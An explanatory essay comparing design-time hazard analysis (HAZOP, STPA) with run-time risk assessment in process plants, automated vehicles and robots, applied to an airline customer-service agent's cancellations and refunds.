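# Hazard Analysis Before Deployment or for Each Plan

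## What is being compared

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the hazards in a system, their causes, and the measures that prevent or limit them. Engineers use it on chemical plants, aircraft and vehicles, and most of their methods assume a design that a team can examine part by part. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for its user, fits that assumption badly because it puts together a new course of action for every task. Its developers can study in advance everything the agent is able to do. They can also have a person or another program study each proposed course of action before the agent carries it out. Engineers in process safety, automated driving, electronic trading and AI have divided the work between these two stages in different ways.

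### Hazards and two ways of finding them

A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to harm. This definition follows the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which distinguishes a hazard from both the harm it leads to and its causes. In one of the handbook's examples, engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot change the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the release is the hazard. On an aircraft, a hydraulic leak or a failed brake is a cause of a hazard, and analysts consider it later.

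Harm here includes more than injury. The handbook's list of possible losses includes failed missions, leaked information and dissatisfied customers, which matters for software agents because many of them cannot physically hurt anyone. In this sense, an airline is in a hazardous state while it holds money it owes a passenger. Inverting that hazard gives the safety constraint that the airline must not keep money it owes.

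A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured team discussion of a design. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the method, and it became standard after an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*. An experienced leader gathers specialists from several disciplines around up-to-date drawings of the plant. They divide the plant into nodes, such as a section of pipe, a vessel or one step of a batch procedure, and state what the designers intend each node to do. They then combine guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "after") with parameters such as flow and temperature to get deviations such as no flow, higher temperature or reverse flow. The team drops meaningless combinations. For each remaining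 deviation, it looks for causes, follows the consequences, lists the existing safeguards, recommends changes and records the results in a worksheet. When judging consequences, the team ignores the protective equipment already in the design, so that a relief valve on the drawing does not make an overpressure look harmless. The results depend on what the team members think of, and Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure can leave practitioners wrongly believing that they have found everything.

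System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from control. Its premise is that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, which includes cases where no component has failed. The analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which feedback comes back. Next they take each control action and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. Last, they work out scenarios that explain how the unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could go astray on its way to execution. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

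- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it wrongly;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake may fail to act on landing, act during take-off, act too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Whether a brake command is dangerous depends on what the aircraft is doing, so the analysts have to write that context into every entry. The handbook calls the four categories provably complete, but that claim does not cover the contexts, which the analysts still have to supply.

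### An airline agent with 10,000 plans a day

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent can look up, change, cancel and refund bookings, and proposes 10,000 plans a day. Similar agents already exist as research systems. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the airline agent in τ²-bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. These let the agent search for flights, book and cancel reservations, change the flights, passengers or baggage on a reservation, send a certificate, and transfer the customer to a human.

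The agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, with their permitted arguments, such as which booking, which passenger and how much money. A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, proposed for one task before the task starts. A plan template is a reusable pattern of actions whose details the agent fills in for each task. For example, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles the request "cancel my reservation and refund me" by joining a stored cancellation procedure to a stored refund procedure.

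Design-time analysis is hazard analysis of the action space or of the plan templates, done once before deployment. Per-plan analysis is done at run time on one particular plan, before it is approved. The action space is far smaller than the space of plans. Fourteen tools, each with four ways of being unsafe, give an STPA team 56 headings to cover, though a single heading may involve many contexts. The same tools can be called in 14⁵, or 537,824, different sequences of five, not counting variations in details such as names and booking numbers.

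Per-plan analysis needs a readable plan before anything has happened. Some proposed system designs guarantee this. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for "open agencies", in which generative models propose plans, independent critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. In principle, one capable model could fill all of these roles. Drexler mainly has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he also gives travel planning as an everyday example.

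The same arrangement creates a problem of volume. A person usually takes longer to write a plan by hand than a colleague takes to check it. A generative model writes plans faster than a person can check them, and in Drexler's scheme it produces many more than anyone will use. Even if the airline's 10,000 are only the plans that reach the approval stage, they arrive at an average of one every nine seconds, day and night, which is too fast for any single human reviewer to read and think about each booking.

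### One request under each option

A passenger writes to the airline and asks it to cancel her reservation and refund her. The agent proposes a plan with a branch. It will look up the booking, check that she has not yet flown any part of it, and work out how long ago she made it. If that was within the last 24 hours it will cancel the booking and return the fare to her card; otherwise it will decline and explain why. (Both conditions are among the rules of the test airline that He and colleagues use.)

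A design-time analysis would have dealt with this request months earlier, without knowing about the passenger. The analysts would have treated "cancel" and "refund" as control actions and searched for the contexts that make them unsafe. The method doesn't require a physical command; *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) teaches it with a command called "Cmd X". For the airline agent, part of the resulting table might look like this:

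| | Cancel | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The passenger asks in time, the agent leaves the booking open, and the deadline passes | The airline has cancelled the flight, the passenger wants her money back, and the agent sends none |
| Given wrongly | The agent cancels a booking that the passenger has partly flown | The agent refunds more than the passenger paid, or pays a stranger's card |
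| Wrong time or order | The agent cancels the old flight before it has secured a seat on the new one | The agent refunds first, the cancellation then fails, and the passenger has both the seat and the money |
| Wrong duration | No entry, because a cancellation has no duration | No entry, for the same reason |

The "not given" row is easy to overlook because people tend to picture an unsafe agent as one that does too much. But a blocked or missing action can be as hazardous as a reckless one. The US Department of Transportation states that a passenger is entitled to a refund if the airline cancels the flight for any reason and she chooses not to travel and does not accept vouchers or other compensation. The same holds if the airline moves a domestic departure at least three hours earlier, or an international one at least six. An agent that applied only the 24-hour rule would deny such a passenger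 her refund, and the airline would be keeping her money unlawfully. Any assessment of a scheme that makes an agent safer by refusing more plans must therefore include the harm those refusals cause.

Per-plan analysis would begin with this booking and this passenger. The reservation might cover two people, only one of whom has written in. She might have forgotten a second booking that departs from the city where this one lands. The airline might have cancelled her outbound flight an hour ago, which would make the plan's refusal branch wrong for her. An evaluator with access to the records could notice any of these problems and trace the consequences, but it would have to do so while she waits and then repeat the analysis for the next plan.

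A rule check is a fast automatic test of a plan or an action against limits written in advance. Here it would check whether the passenger has flown any part of the booking, whether she made it within the last 24 hours, and whether the refund is no larger than the fare. It would apply the same tests to all 10,000 plans. But nobody wrote a rule about reservations with two passengers, so the plan that strands the second traveller passes. A rule check detects breaches of known rules but not new hazards. It applies an earlier hazard analysis and can be no better than that analysis. The three-hour threshold for schedule changes, for example, would make a good rule, but somebody would first have to notice that the agent needed it.

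### Cost, latency, depth and coverage

The comparison includes the resources each kind of analysis uses, mainly people's time and computing. The airline does a design-time analysis once and repeats it when necessary. It does per-plan analysis 10,000 times a day, so a small difference in the resources used by one analysis adds up to a large one over a year.

Latency is the delay that an analysis adds between proposing a plan and starting it. A design-time study may take weeks, but the team finishes it before the passenger writes, so she waits only for the resulting rule checks, which add very little delay. With a per-plan analysis, the passenger waits for the whole analysis to run. How much this matters depends on the task. A passenger asking about next month's holiday can wait a minute, but one trying to rebook onto tonight's flight may lose the last seat in that time.

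Depth is how far an analysis traces the causes, interactions and consequences of each hazard. For the hazard "the agent refunds more than the passenger paid", a shallow analysis might only recommend a cap on each refund. A deeper analysis also looks for causes, and may find that when the payment system times out, the agent assumes the refund failed and sends it again. Each payment is within the cap, but the total is double the fare, so the cap needs to apply to the whole booking.

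Coverage is the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds:

coverage = real hazards found ÷ all real hazards

Coverage can't be measured directly because nobody knows the total number of hazards. Reported figures rely on a substitute for that total, such as the combined findings of several teams or a record of past accidents, and are only as good as the substitute. When time is short, a team may also have to choose between coverage and depth, for example between listing forty hazards in an afternoon and understanding five.

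### Four positions, mostly held in mixtures

One position is to analyse the action space or the templates once, thoroughly, and let the system run within the resulting limits. A second is to assess risk during operation. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that developers of highly automated systems face unknowns that they cannot resolve before deployment but the system often can once it is running. Their approach relies on dynamic risk assessment, which estimates risk during operation from the current state of the system and its surroundings. A third, familiar from process plants, is to do both in layers, with a study of the whole plant followed by a job safety analysis and a permit for each job. The fourth is to turn the advance analysis into rule checks and run them on everything, as firms do with orders in electronic trading.

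Hardly anyone holds either position in a pure form. The run-time assessment that Schneider and colleagues describe ranges from an easy check to sophisticated reasoning, and it uses models containing knowledge about risk, much of which engineers have to work out beforehand. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) surveys methods for systems that change their own behaviour while running, and sorts them into design-time methods and hybrids. The hybrids find the causes of hazards in advance, then check during operation whether the system is exposed to them. The dispute is therefore over how much of the analysis to do before deployment and how much during operation, and the answer may differ between actions within a single system.

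Diemert and Weber group the changes such a system can make by the assurance each one needs, and the groups carry over to the airline agent fairly well. Some actions do not affect safety, such as listing the airports the airline serves. Others are safe in all circumstances, which a design-time analysis can show; handing the customer to a human agent probably belongs here, provided someone answers. A third group, which includes cancelling a booking, can be studied in advance but is safe only under certain conditions, so the system has to confirm at run time that those conditions hold. The last group is plans that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as rerouting a family of five around a storm on three separate bookings, and these need some assessment at run time. Most of the disagreement is about where the boundary between the last two groups lies and how many of the 10,000 plans fall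 in the last one.

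## The case for analysing the whole action space before deployment

Engineers who favour design-time analysis would leave very few of the airline's 10,000 daily plans to judgement at run time. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, did much to spread this view through HAZOP, and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it further in STPA. Functional safety standards, which cover electronics and software used to prevent accidents, also require hazard analysis early in the design process. The general standard, IEC 61508, places hazard and risk analysis before the specification of any safety function, because the analysis determines what the function must do and how reliable it has to be. At the strictest of the standard's four levels, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average. An engineer can't justify that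 figure without knowing which hazard the function guards against.

### Four months on one design

HAZOP grew out of a single study. In the early 1960s ICI was designing a phenol plant, and three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design, according to C&I's *Safety first* (2016). That comes to about 150 person-days before the plant was built. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* credits Ken Gee, a production manager who borrowed "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions. His study exposed many hazards and operating problems that ICI would otherwise have missed. Kletz was too busy running existing plants to take much interest, and became an advocate only after he moved to a full-time safety job.

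The exact year HAZOP originated is uncertain. Rausand (2005) dates its basis to 1963. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the fully developed method to 1968. Mocellin and colleagues place the origin in the 1970s, which fits the method's spread outside ICI better than its invention.

Connon, a process safety consultant, estimates that a full HAZOP now takes a team of eight up to six weeks, or about 240 person-days. He wants companies to use HAZOP less, and thinks a checklist, which takes 24 to 40 person-days, often works as well when a design repeats an earlier one. The airline's agent proposes 3.65 million plans a year, so even 240 eight-hour days come to less than two seconds of human attention per plan.

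Engineers who have run these studies also say they are worth the effort. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history of process safety at the company's Australian branch, describes a HAZOP near Sydney that took two days a week for nine months. The chemist who had developed the process recalled that the new plant worked well from its first day, whereas an earlier plant for the same product had needed more than three months of start-up and many changes. In another case, ICI Australia and an unrelated American company bought the same design for a polypropylene plant. ICI spent about a year on a HAZOP and had no process problems at start-up. The American company skipped the study, started up 18 months late and had great difficulty making a product to specification. These are recollections by people who believed in the method, and the two companies may have differed in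 other ways.

The months of meetings also give people with different knowledge time to correct each other. On the refund tool, a payments engineer would know about the time-outs that lead to double refunds, and a call-centre worker would know about shared bookings. The team can also stop when it gets tired. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can overtake a HAZOP team in less than five minutes, and advises the leader to end the session even if the team is halfway through a node. An evaluator judging a plan while a passenger waits can't postpone the decision until the next day.

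Project deadlines reduce this advantage somewhat. In *HAZOP Failure*, Feltoe (2013) describes leaders who have to fit the study into time someone else has allocated, with extra pressure when engineers have flown in from overseas. If the time is plainly too short, he wants the leader to choose the most important systems and review those properly, and he rejects quick "mini" HAZOPs of everything.

### Removing a hazard from the design

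Kletz thought the official inquiry into the Flixborough explosion had missed a lesson. The process converted only 6% of its raw material on each pass and recycled the rest, so the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material. A more efficient process would have left much less to explode. He published this argument in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and later developed it into principles of inherently safer design. He argued that engineers should hold less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, or use it under milder conditions. They should also design the plant to limit the effects of a failure, because protective equipment added afterwards may fail or be neglected.

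Flavell-While reports that ICI's fatal accident rate fell from 7 to 2.5 per 100 million working hours during Kletz's fourteen years as safety adviser, and that deaths from process accidents almost stopped. ICI made many other changes in those years, so the fall is weak evidence for any one method.

The refund tool offers the same kind of choice. If its arguments include a card number, the agent can pay a stranger, and somebody has to check the number in every plan. If the tool can return money only to the card used to pay for the booking, no plan can use it to pay a stranger, whatever the agent's reasoning. Passengers whose cards have expired will then need another way to get a refund, perhaps through a member of staff. An evaluator who reviews one plan at a time can approve, amend or refuse it, but cannot remove the card number from the tool's arguments.

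Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform that studied the degasser, a simple vessel that separates gas from returning drilling mud and that companies often buy off the shelf. The team saw that a large inflow of gas could blow out the vessel's liquid seal, so the designers made the seal deeper. On Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig lost in 2010, hydrocarbons blew the seal of an off-the-shelf degasser and released gas into the drilling area. Crawley believes that a deeper seal, together with another change from the Clyde study, could have reduced the damage and possibly prevented the loss of the rig. That is a judgement in hindsight, but the Clyde team did find the hazard at the design stage.

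Construction researchers have tested the more general claim that early decisions lead to better safety measures. Advocates of early analysis often cite a theoretical curve, published in 1997, on which the ability to influence safety falls steeply as a project moves from concept to construction. In *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, Lingard, Saunders and colleagues compared the curve with 23 real projects, ten in Australia and New Zealand and thirteen in the United States. With the people on each project, they picked out 43 pieces of work that posed a safety problem, such as demolishing a lecture theatre or erecting a roof, and held 288 interviews to find out how the builders controlled each hazard and when they had decided to do so.

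The researchers scored each measure: 5 for eliminating the hazard, 4 for substituting something safer, 3 for an engineered barrier, 2 for a work procedure and 1 for protective equipment such as a helmet. They then averaged the scores for each piece of work. The average tended to be higher when the project team had chosen a larger share of the measures before construction began, with a correlation of 0.737. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.54, so timing statistically accounts for a little over half of the variation in the averages.

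The score ranks types of measure and doesn't count injuries. The correlation also pools two groups with very different averages, 3.69 for the Australasian cases and 2.48 for the American ones. If the Australasian teams also tended to decide earlier, other differences between the countries may explain part of the result. In some jobs, few hazards can be eliminated at any stage. The lowest score, 1.73, went to managing traffic on a bridge that had to stay open during resurfacing.

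The argument from timing is weaker for software, because the airline's developers may be able to change the refund tool in an afternoon, even after launch, while a builder can't easily move a column after the concrete has set. The ranking of measures applies better. Removing the card number from the tool eliminates a hazard, while an instruction telling the agent to check the card is closer to a work procedure and protects the airline only when the agent follows it.

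### From a loss to a testable constraint

The analysts use STPA to turn a general worry about refunds into a rule that a programmer can test. They begin with two losses: the airline loses money, or a passenger does. The corresponding hazards are that the airline has paid out more on a booking than it owes, or that it is holding money it owes a passenger.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure. The agent sends a refund command, with a booking reference and an amount, to the payment system. The payment system reports whether the refund is paid, rejected or pending. The reservation system sends the agent a record of what the passenger paid, which flights she has taken and whether the booking is still live. The analysts can then use this diagram to write out four unsafe control actions, each with its context, and turn each into a constraint.

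| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives no refund although the airline has cancelled the flight and the passenger has turned down the alternatives | Money withheld | The airline must pay by the legal deadline whenever both conditions hold |
| The agent refunds more than the passenger is due | Overpayment | Total refunds on a booking must not exceed the total due |
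| The agent refunds the fare before the reservation system has confirmed the cancellation | Overpayment | The payment system must reject a fare refund on a live booking |
| The agent sends a second refund while the first is still pending | Overpayment | Pending refunds must count towards the total |

The analysts then ask how each of these could come about. The last row covers the double refund after a time-out. Together with the second row, it gives a single condition for every refund on a booking:

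refunds paid + refunds pending + new refund ≤ total due back to the passenger

A programmer can test this before any passenger uses the system. For a passenger who is due $400, the first test sends a $400 refund, holds back the payment system's reply, and sends the same refund again. The payment system must reject the repeat. In a second test, the first refund definitely fails, and the repeat must go through. Otherwise the constraint would cause the other hazard, in which the airline keeps money it owes the passenger. The check belongs in the payment system, where it works even if the agent is wrong about what has happened. It still depends on a correct figure for the total due, so the analysts must also examine how the airline calculates that figure.

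The first row of the table strongly supports analysing hazards in advance. If the agent never proposes a refund, an evaluator of plans has no refund plan to examine. Once analysts have written the constraint, the airline can search daily for cancelled flights whose passengers have not been refunded.

HAZOP's guide words also work on written procedures, which are the nearest industrial equivalent of a plan template. Crawley reports that a HAZOP of one procedure, done for a 2015 guide to the method, unexpectedly showed that the procedure itself was dangerous. If an agent builds its plans from stored procedures, fixing one after such a finding would correct every plan that uses it.

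Both methods leave a record that an outsider can check. An auditor can start from a loss in the STPA analysis and trace it to the constraints and their tests. A HAZOP worksheet, as Mocellin and colleagues describe it, lists the team members, the drawings they examined and the date, and gives every entry a reference number. A regulator could read a file like that for the refund tool in a day or two, but could read only a sample of 3.65 million separate assessments. However, the file proves little if nobody acts on it, and Crawley has seen some evidence that companies treat HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions it recommends.

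### Computing every answer in advance

Some robotics researchers go further and compute a safe response to every state in their model before the robot moves. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a seven-joint robot arm that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. A table covering the position and speed of every joint would be far too large, so *CSymPlan* models only the position and velocity of the arm's tip and divides their possible values into a finite grid of cells.

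For each cell and each permitted acceleration, a program works out every cell that the tip could reach next, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors up to a stated size. Where it has to approximate, it includes too many cells rather than too few. It then works backwards from the goal. Write G for the goal cells, S for the safe cells, and F(s, u) for all the cells that acceleration u could lead to from cell s. The program starts with W = G and repeats one step until W stops growing:

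W ← G ∪ {s in S : for some u, every cell in F(s, u) is in W}

The program adds a safe cell to the set if some acceleration leads from it only to cells already in the set. From any cell in the final set, the arm can reach the goal safely under any permitted disturbance. The program stores a suitable acceleration for each of these cells. During operation, the controller measures the arm's state, finds the matching cell and looks up the stored acceleration. This takes the same short time however hard the original problem was.

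In the simulated tests, the preparation took 290 seconds, with 75 spent building the model and 215 on the backward computation. A conventional path planner needed 6.2 seconds on average. Once prepared, CSymPlan took 0.05 milliseconds per control step, against 3.6 for the fastest alternative, a neural network version of predictive control. The time saved makes up for the 290 seconds after about 82,000 steps, or 82 seconds at the real arm's rate of 1,000 steps per second. CSymPlan completed every simulated trial with no safety violations. The four alternatives succeeded in 76% to 95% of trials and broke a safety limit in 3.5% to 10%.

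The guarantee covers the tip of the arm and whatever tool it holds, but not a collision at the elbow. It applies only if the disturbances stay within the assumed bounds and the obstacles match their positions in the model. Any change to the workspace, the obstacles or the goal invalidates the table. For changing scenes, Narendra and colleagues built a second version that keeps the grid but repeats the backward computation during operation.

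ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also uses precomputed tables. It warns of an approaching aircraft and advises a manoeuvre, such as a climb. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states (including the aircraft's relative height and climb rates), the available advisories, and the probability of each next state. They assign a very large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier advisory. A computer works backwards through the model to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each state, and stores the results in the tables. In flight, the system estimates the current state about once a second and uses the tables to choose the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The tables can be very large, and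 researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them in much less memory.

Part of the airline's refund decision would fit in a table as well. Four yes-or-no facts make 16 combinations: whether the passenger has flown any part of the booking, whether she made it in the last 24 hours, whether the airline has cancelled a remaining flight, and whether a refund is pending. A team can decide in advance whether the agent should pay, decline or refer the case to a person for each combination. Working through all 16 would reveal the case of a passenger whose return flight is cancelled by the airline after she has flown out. The airline owes her part of the fare, but an agent following a simple rule against refunding partly flown bookings would refuse to pay her. The table would still cover only the facts that the team chose.

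### Whether worst-case analysis makes a system too restrictive

The main objection is that people who analyse a system in advance have to assume the worst. They don't know which passenger will write or what her records will show, so a limit that one booking in a thousand needs may end up applying to all of them. CSymPlan has this problem because it deliberately overestimates where the arm might go, so it can reject a starting point from which a safe path exists. In the simulated trials, the arm's path averaged 1.25 metres, only about 10% longer than with the neural network controller, and it reached the goal slightly sooner. Those trials can't show how often the method would refuse a harder task. Narendra and colleagues say they do not promise that the version that recomputes during operation will complete every task, and they count a safe stop separately from a success.

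The methods themselves give defenders of advance analysis a partial answer. An STPA constraint includes its context, so the limit on refunds rises and falls with what the airline owes on each booking. ACAS X weighs outcomes by their probability, so it does not order a climb just because a collision is possible. In both cases, engineers set the rule beforehand and the system fills in the details at run time.

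They can also defend a narrow action space as a deliberate choice, for the same reason that Kletz wanted less flammable material in the plant. The airline might decide that its agent will never refund more than $1,000 or change a group booking. If these limits send 200 of the 10,000 daily requests to staff, at ten minutes each, they add about 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four or five people full-time. The 200 passengers also wait longer, and some may miss a flight they could have caught. An airline could reasonably accept the extra work and delays in exchange for an agent whose largest possible mistake is small, especially in its first months of use.

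This defence works best where the system can decline a task and somebody else can take it over. A self-driving car in motorway traffic can't hand over the driving in this way. If its designers assume bad conditions throughout, as automotive safety standards encourage them to do, the car will keep the following distance it needs on a wet night even when the road is dry and quiet.

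## The case for assessing risk during operation in vehicles and robots

An automated car can measure or estimate many of the conditions its designers had to assume, such as how wet the road is and how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Many researchers in automated driving and robotics therefore want to do part of the hazard analysis during operation.

Proponents of assessing risk during operation mainly criticize the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers who follow the standard take a malfunction, such as unwanted full braking, and consider it in various driving situations. They rate how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. If the injuries could be fatal and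 the situation is common, the level is B when almost any driver could control the malfunction, but D when nobody is there to take over.

Haupt (2025), in *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, objects that this procedure assumes the worst operating conditions and relies heavily on a human driver to take control. In Haupt's view, the resulting designs are safe but perform worse and are available less often. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, go further and argue that strict worst-case assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost.

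### The price of assuming the worst

A formula for following distance shows how large the effect can be. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use it to find the gap a car needs if it is to stop in time when the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. When both are travelling at speed v, the gap is

d = v²/2a − v²/2b + vr

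where a is the car's own maximum deceleration, b is that of the vehicle ahead, and r is the delay before the car's brakes act. Take a speed of 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds, and a vehicle ahead that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A car that knows it has good grip and can brake at 7 needs a gap of 13 metres. Designers who have to fix the gap beforehand must pair their own car's braking on a wet road, say 4, with the other vehicle's best braking on a dry one. They get 47 metres, and in busy traffic other drivers will keep moving into a space that size.

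Schneider and colleagues make a similar complaint about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances between cars. Engineers set its parameters during development. Human drivers break the resulting rules quite often, so a car that always obeys them may drive too cautiously for the traffic around it, which could make it less safe.

The other objection is that nobody can list everything that could happen on an open road. Feth (2020) argues in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* that developers can't analyse the whole range of behaviour of a system built to handle unforeseen situations during development. Pek, Koschi and Althoff add in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that grouping similar situations still leaves too many to verify in practice.

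An STPA analyst could fairly answer that design-time analysis never needed such a list, because a single context, such as "the gap is too short for the car to stop", covers many roads. But the values of a and b are available only while the car is driving, and much of the case for run-time assessment depends on values like these.

### Monitor, project, rate, choose

Schneider and colleagues describe dynamic risk assessment as part of a repeating cycle, which they compare to how a person operates a dangerous machine. The system monitors its surroundings and its own condition. It predicts the situation a short time ahead, using assumptions about how others will behave, and rates the risk of that predicted situation. It then chooses a behaviour that keeps the risk acceptable while still carrying out the task.

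A car might be driving at 40 km/h towards a parked delivery van on a damp street. Its sensors detect the van, the road surface and the car's speed, and it plans for a pedestrian who might step out from behind the van. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs about 16 metres to stop, and a collision at 40 km/h could kill. At 25 km/h it would need only 7 metres, so it slows down until it has passed the van, whereas on an empty road it would have kept its speed.

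The same cycle would suit some of the airline agent's work. A refund that is routine in the morning becomes riskier in the afternoon if the payment system has started to time out, because time-outs lead to double payments. An agent that monitored the payment system could pass refunds to staff until the time-outs stopped.

The machine also has to determine what it can currently do, which Schneider and colleagues treat as a separate assessment. In one of their examples, the maker of a round baler wants the baler to control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, but doesn't know which tractor a farmer will own. The maker's engineers analyse the hazards of the combination, such as unwanted acceleration, and write a conditional safety certificate that lists several possible guarantees and the conditions each one requires. When the farmer connects the machines, they exchange data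 on what they can guarantee. The baler checks which conditions hold and may, for instance, set a lower maximum speed. The check uses simple yes-or-no logic, and safety experts have approved every variant beforehand.

Rating the risk is the harder part of the cycle. Some methods estimate how often harm is likely to occur under present conditions. Others try to prove that one planned trajectory, a path with a time attached to every point, can't end in a collision.

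### Estimating a rate of harm with bow-tie diagrams

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers have long used in design-time analysis. The diagram, named for its shape, shows threats on the left, which are events that could start an accident. Lines run from the threats to a central event, at which control is lost, and then to the consequences on the right. Each barrier along these lines may stop the sequence.

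The diagram for the simulated city car covers one hazard, a collision with something in the road. The threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a slow or stopped vehicle in the car's path. The central event is the car approaching one of them too fast. The neural network that steers the car and sets its speed is the barrier before that event, and an automatic emergency brake is the barrier after it.

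Hartsell and colleagues make the threat rates and the barriers' chances of working depend on the current state, which includes the weather, any known faults and the readings of the car's monitors. For one threat with n barriers between it and a consequence, the calculation in state s is

rate of consequence = rate of threat × P(barrier 1 fails in s) × … × P(barrier n fails in s)

Suppose the car meets 0.5 threats a minute. On a clear day, the neural network fails to slow down in time for 10% of them, and the emergency brake fails in 20% of the cases that reach it. The collision rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 a minute, or one collision every 100 minutes. Then heavy rain sets in and dirt blurs a camera, and the failure probabilities rise to 50% and 40%. The collision rate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 a minute, or one every ten minutes, even though the car meets no more threats than before.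 If that rate exceeds a limit set in advance, the car can stop. Where several threats lead to the same central event, the program adds their contributions.

The failure probabilities come from simulation before deployment. To study the neural network, the researchers ran 300 scenes in which the car met a single slow or stopped vehicle and no other threat. If n scenes had a particular fault, such as a blurred left camera, and the car lost control in k of them, they estimated the failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 11 failures in 48 scenes, the estimate would be 12/50, or 24%. They did this for blur and for blockage on each of three cameras, then fitted a curve for a seventh quantity, a score that rises when the images look unlike the network's training data. Estimating each condition separately saves much work, since the six yes-or-no conditions alone have 64 combinations, but it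 assumes that the conditions act independently.

Hartsell and colleagues then compared the estimates with the collisions in about 600 further simulated runs. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. They also compared their changing estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute. This was the true average over all the runs, so it was more accurate than any figure a designer could have had beforehand. The changing estimate still fitted the outcomes better, by 30.9 on a logarithmic scale of probability. Over 608 runs, that is a modest gain, making each outcome about 5% more probable on average. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

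These crash rates are for a car that drives poorly. The study was possible because the car crashed nearly once a minute, which gave plenty of failures to count. In a car fit for sale, collisions come from rare combinations of faults and bad conditions, and random simulation would produce few of them. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this and propose steering the simulations towards rare cases in future work.

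The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. In the clear-day example, this means both fail for 2% of threats. If the emergency brake failed every time the neural network did, both would fail for 10%, and the collision rate would be 0.05 a minute instead of 0.01. Including the weather in the state removes part of this problem, because the program can raise both probabilities when it rains. A shared cause left out of the state, such as a loose power connector, would still make the estimate too low.

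Adding up the risk takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply the readings lengthen each cycle of the driving software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in the extra time.

In a second simulation, an underwater robot was following a pipeline when one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency. The estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 25%. The robot's software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. Hartsell and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the cycle worked as intended, updating the estimate after both the fault and the remedy.

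SINADRA, a framework from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, replaces the bow-tie with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. Schneider and colleagues explain that earlier risk measures from the institute used quantities that apply anywhere, such as how severe a collision would be, and left out the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the ways road users react to one another, all of which SINADRA includes. For example, two pedestrians might be standing at the same distance from the kerb, one waiting at a crossing and the other talking to a friend with her back to the road. A calculation of time to collision gives the same result for both, but a Bayesian network can give the first a much higher probability of stepping out. Experts can write the tables, or a program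 can learn them from data. The output is a risk class for one of the car's possible behaviours, such as driving on at its present speed.

### Proving that a way out remains

Crashes can still happen occasionally when the estimated risk is low. Researchers who verify trajectories want to prove that a particular plan can't cause a collision as long as stated assumptions hold.

Some methods for assessing risk during operation use reachable sets. A car's reachable set is every state it could be in at a given time, given any starting position, sensor error, disturbance and control input within stated limits. From this, a program can work out the area of road the car might occupy, and it does the same for every other road user. If the automated car's area never overlaps anyone else's, the plan is safe under the assumptions. Simulations of the plan can't establish this, because they sample only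 some of the possibilities. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, give an example of a drone flying past an obstacle. One million random simulations found seven collisions, while a single reachable-set calculation immediately showed that a collision might be possible.

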